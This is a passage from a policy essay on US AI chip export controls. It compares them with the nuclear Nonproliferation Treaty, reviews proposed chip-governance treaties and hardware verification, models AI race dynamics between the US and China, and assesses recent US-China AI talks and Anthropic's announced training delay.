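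This reply is correct about motives, and it refutes the argument that the controls must be competitive simply because the United States benefits from them. It is less convincing about design. The five nuclear powers include bitter rivals, so the treaty does not protect one side's advantage. A country without nuclear weapons that accepts inspectors can also buy a reactor from any of the five, even if it is on bad terms with the seller's government. A Chinese AI company has no equivalent safety conditions it could meet to buy the chips. The closest nuclear parallel to an exception made for strategic reasons is the India waiver, which supporters of nonproliferation regard as a failure of the system.

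### China's claim to peaceful use

China has made its own version of the Article IV argument. In December 2021, ten months before the first chip rule, it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology. The resolution included an objection to undue restrictions on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes, and the Assembly adopted it over the opposition of the United States and most of its allies. In December 2022, China challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) by requesting consultations, the first step in a formal dispute. It accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to obstruct normal trade. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security.

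The objection is legally weak. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, WTO rules contain a security exception, and Article IV covers only nuclear energy. No treaty gives a country a right to AI chips. The right to nuclear energy is also conditional, since it belongs to states that have renounced nuclear weapons or, like China, are recognised nuclear-weapon states.

The political objection is harder to dismiss, because most uses of AI chips are peaceful and peaceful use is part of the NPT bargain. Some early American advocates of controls also wanted to allow peaceful use. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that helped bring the idea of controls to Washington, recommended blocking chips for uses such as weapons design and surveillance but broadly permitting exports to China for peaceful, commercial purposes. In 2022, BIS found these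 two kinds of use hard to tell apart, though inspections might have helped.

### Proposals for a real nonproliferation regime

Belfield would build on the existing controls with a Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls an NPT for AI. It would come in four phases. First, the United States and its allies would give every advanced chip a unique identity and record its movements in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Next, suppliers would keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, and auditors would make random checks. In the third phase, manufacturers would build security features into the chips. One confirms a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Another makes the chip slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a signed certificate. Finally, members would supply large quantities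 of chips only to states that an International AI Agency had found to be following its safety rules. A state that came into compliance could buy again.

Belfield raises three objections to his plan. First, it would create incentives to smuggle chips, develop more efficient algorithms and build domestic chip industries. Second, it would divide the world by who is allowed a dangerous capability, which countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent. Third, it could antagonise China further. He answers that the existing controls already create the same incentives, and that the plan would at least give China a path to access, which it now lacks.

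Belfield's list of problems omits the order of the phases. The first three would make any embargo more effective, whatever its purpose, and he says the initial goal would be to preserve the allies' leverage. Only the fourth would turn the controls into a nonproliferation regime, and a government could stop before reaching it. He also thinks an agency of US allies, without China, is more likely. In that case, China would have to comply with rules its rivals wrote to gain access, and those rivals would judge whether it had complied.

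Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) starts from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear energy alongside controls on the bomb. It proposes an agreement whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with poorer countries, and keep chips and dangerous models from non-members. The shared benefits, which might include cash or subsidised access to models, would compensate members for the costs of regulation. This comes closer to Articles IV and VI of the Nonproliferation Treaty than the present controls do, because the suppliers would have to give something up.

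O'Keefe acknowledges that the restrictive part could at first look much like a new CoCom. He suggests formal procedures might let smaller members check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful ones. He leaves open whether non-democracies could join, though he notes China has shown some interest in preventing catastrophe. He also doubts that governments would regulate their own military projects or national champions as strictly as they regulate other companies. The NPT has had similar trouble with its nuclear powers.

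The furthest-reaching plan is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published in November 2025. It begins with the United States and China as joint leaders. Each would have a veto, and both would accept the same limits:

- No party could carry out a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the scale of many models that existed in 2025.
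- Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- Chip sales between parties would have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial.

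The data-centre threshold in the BIS rule of November 2026 is about 47 times the size of the smallest cluster that the draft would monitor. More importantly, the draft, unlike the rule, would cover American data centres as well as everyone else's. It would also place stricter limits on its leading members than the NPT placed on the nuclear powers, which were allowed to keep their weapons. But two countries would still have vetoes over everyone else's AI, so the complaint about hierarchy applies to the draft too.

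Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead and that no government was ready to sign it. They concentrated on training because they thought in 2025 that existing models could do little to speed up AI research. They wrote that the agreement would need more invasive controls on how people run models if models could automate much of that research, and models are now much closer to doing so.

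All of these plans need inspectors or machines that can do their job, and the chip controls have supplied neither. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that the controls depend on being able to check who is using a chip, and for what, after its sale, but provide no way to do so. Of the 20 technical mechanisms Ansari assessed, those most useful for verifying a treaty, such as meters inside the chip that count its operations, are the furthest from ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Mechanisms begun in 2026 would therefore reach wide deployment between about 2031 and 2034, by which time chip manufacturing may be less concentrated.

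Rival powers would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could design its own security processor and that a chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they checked one device in a thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. Scher and colleagues would begin without such hardware, using people and cameras inside the data centres, so the United States and China would have to admit each other's inspectors.

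## Do the controls fuel a race with China and hinder cooperation?

AI safety researchers disagree about the chip controls. Supporters hope that a lead over China will give American developers time to be careful, and that the United States could one day trade access to chips for an agreement. Critics expect the controls to make China more distrustful and more self-sufficient, which would speed up the race and leave the United States with nothing to trade. So far the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI, but the talks have produced little, and American companies have given up very little of their lead for safety.

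### The safety case

One argument for the controls is that they could reduce the number of developers at the frontier, which would help if rivalry pushes developers to cut corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. But the controls have a limited effect on the number of developers, because they leave the American ones in place and have not driven out the Chinese ones.

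The more important argument is that American developers can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and the controls lengthen that lead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei argued that China's access to millions of chips would determine whether the world had one leading AI power or two. He was mainly worried about Chinese military dominance, but a lead can also allow developers to slow down. When he announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

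Access to chips might also help secure an agreement with China. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025) attacked the Trump administration for dropping the Diffusion rule. A reader, Thane Ruthenis, commented that keeping chips in Western hands would make it easier to ban dangerous AI research later, either by controlling supply chains or by negotiating with China. Ruthenis thought this argument fairly solid but would still have given up that advantage for a few more years before human-level AI arrives. The leverage is hypothetical for now, since BIS has not offered China chips in exchange for limits on AI.

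### Objections and replies

A government under an embargo has reason to suspect that any proposal to limit AI is another way of keeping it behind. One answer is that China and the United States distrusted each other long before 2022, and that rivals can still reach agreements about a shared danger, as Washington and Moscow did with the NPT while CoCom was in force. How much the distrust matters depends on the agreement. Two governments need little trust to set up a hotline, but they would need more to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

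The controls could also push China to make its own chips, destroying the leverage the controls provide. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings commentary arguing that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress because engineers have to learn to do more with less compute. It also cites a CSIS study warning that Chinese firms would replace American technology or design around it. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

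Supporters can reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, since its "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015. The gap in computing capacity also remains wide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres but has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work. The comparison covers two sites rather than two countries and leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

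Even a wide gap gives the United States leverage only if China wants to buy American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, Beijing is accepting a serious shortage now to avoid depending on American suppliers later. More advanced chips might still tempt Beijing, but probably less each year.

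Another objection concerns how people talk about the controls. In August 2023 the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, described "China" as smuggling chips, buying others just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. An AI safety researcher complained that this treated smugglers, private companies and a government as a single opponent, and that such language makes it harder to see outcomes that would benefit both countries. The Center rewrote the passage to say who had done what, and said it avoids recommending a race with China. Another reader partly defended the usual shorthand, arguing that although Google and OpenAI are not the US government, they pay US taxes, obey US laws and would be strategic assets in a conflict.

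The same dispute arose more sharply over Mowshowitz's post, which said that if the United States puts winning the race first, it should at least try to win. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked whether this was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation, and why anyone worried about the race should correct people who were running it badly. A reader called orthonormal replied that Mowshowitz was reasoning from his opponents' premises. Mowshowitz thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon, which is another reason he supports chip controls. His position is therefore consistent, but this does not answer Ngo's worry about the post's effect, since an official persuaded by it would have a better plan for racing.

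The worry that export controls fuel a race matters more if China is not yet racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds it far from clear that China is. The secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are largely missing, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. But it might feel compelled to try if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide. Still, if there is doubt, American officials who describe the race as a settled fact risk pushing China to join one.

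The last objection is that the controls could make war more likely. People who study catastrophic risks raised this possibility when BIS issued the first rule in October 2022, because cutting trade in such an important product means each side would lose less from a break. This matters for Taiwan, since China has less reason to keep TSMC's factories running if it cannot buy their best chips. But the evidence that trade prevents war is mixed. Some scholars also think the most dangerous moment comes when a rising power overtakes the leading one, and the controls might delay that moment, though nobody has shown whether this effect is larger than the effect of reduced trade.

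### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, combines the benefit of a longer lead and the harm of greater hostility in one formula. In its model, several teams compete to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

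The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it does, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its own "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can take some precautions, but if it takes too many, the runner-up can win by taking more risk. Let *s* be the leader's safety, Δ the capability gap and *e* the enmity. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is no more than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore won't try to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest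 safety level that still wins, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap exceeds the enmity.

The numbers below are invented, since nobody has measured enmity between countries, but they show how the two effects trade off.

| Situation | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Controls widen the gap only | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
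| Controls raise both by half | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Controls widen the gap by half and double the enmity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

The controls make this race safer only if they widen the gap by a larger percentage than they raise the enmity. The model also supports the argument for fewer developers. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 83% with two teams and 92% with five.

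Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out uncertainty about capabilities, differences in enmity between teams, and change over time. The gap between teams therefore never shrinks in the model, whereas China's chip industry might narrow the real one. The model also makes safety depend only on the two leading teams, and the companies with the strongest AI systems, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American. If they are close together and competing hard, holding China further back may do little to make the leader more careful.

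Newer models also account for time and trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and suspects the rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the model may also apply to the United States and China. If so, controls that convinced Beijing that Washington would never stop could do more harm than the 2013 formula implies.

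*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down and start again while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk is high enough, the leader can rationally get a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pause until either the research or its rival catches up. The follower races the whole time. This supports the idea that a lead can allow the leader to pause, though the pause may end when the follower catches up. Both firms have the same top speed in the model, so it does not capture chip controls that slow the follower.

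The older and newer models also differ on secrecy. In the older model, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams often take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. In the newer one, Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level once and cannot reward a rival for holding back. Two governments that deal with each other for years are closer to the newer model, so the controls would make restraint harder if they encouraged either government to hide its progress.

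A lead may be most useful early in an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower that agree to hold back. The lead gives the leader time to respond to a breach, because the follower must first close the gap. But in every version of the model where the leader starts with such time, it has less after 24 months. If this is right, a government that wants to trade its lead for an agreement should not wait long to make an offer.

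### What the talks show

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on the technology. The controls had clearly become an obstacle to cooperation, but they did not prevent it entirely. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, although the United States had not lifted the controls.

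Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). In September they agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

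BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and said it went against understandings between the two countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). After the meeting, Trump said he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI.

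This sequence shows that a new restriction, even an awkwardly timed one, need not stop modest cooperation, but we cannot tell from it what the two governments would have agreed to without the controls. They also had other reasons to meet, including a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Beijing may therefore have treated the rule as a familiar bargaining move. None of the agreements required inspections or limits on training, the commitments that distrust would make hardest to reach.

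American reluctance may explain the limited results as well as Chinese resentment does. Hours before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen he again opposed strong regulation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xi risked little by saying this, and it does not prove that China would accept binding limits. But Washington has not tested whether he would accept them, because it has not proposed any, with or without offering chips in return.

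### How much of the lead has gone to caution?

In the 2013 model, the leader uses its whole lead to improve safety. Real companies can also use a lead to earn money or get further ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

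These setbacks matter to a company with close competitors, but they postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly, because smaller-scale research continues while training is delayed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay in training would postpone those capabilities by a median of two to three days. If the American lead over China were three months, that would be about 3% of the lead.

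A supporter of the controls could answer that the lead is worth saving for more dangerous models. Amodei has proposed a law that would make frontier developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would use up most of a three-month lead, so the size of the lead would matter a lot. The law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which a longer lead over China would not.

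With such a law, the controls would no longer be part of a racing policy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a racing country as one that avoids slowing itself and tries to slow its competitors. The United States now fits that description, since it restricts China's chips without requiring its own developers to wait. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That position is hard to reconcile with giving up some of the lead to slow down.
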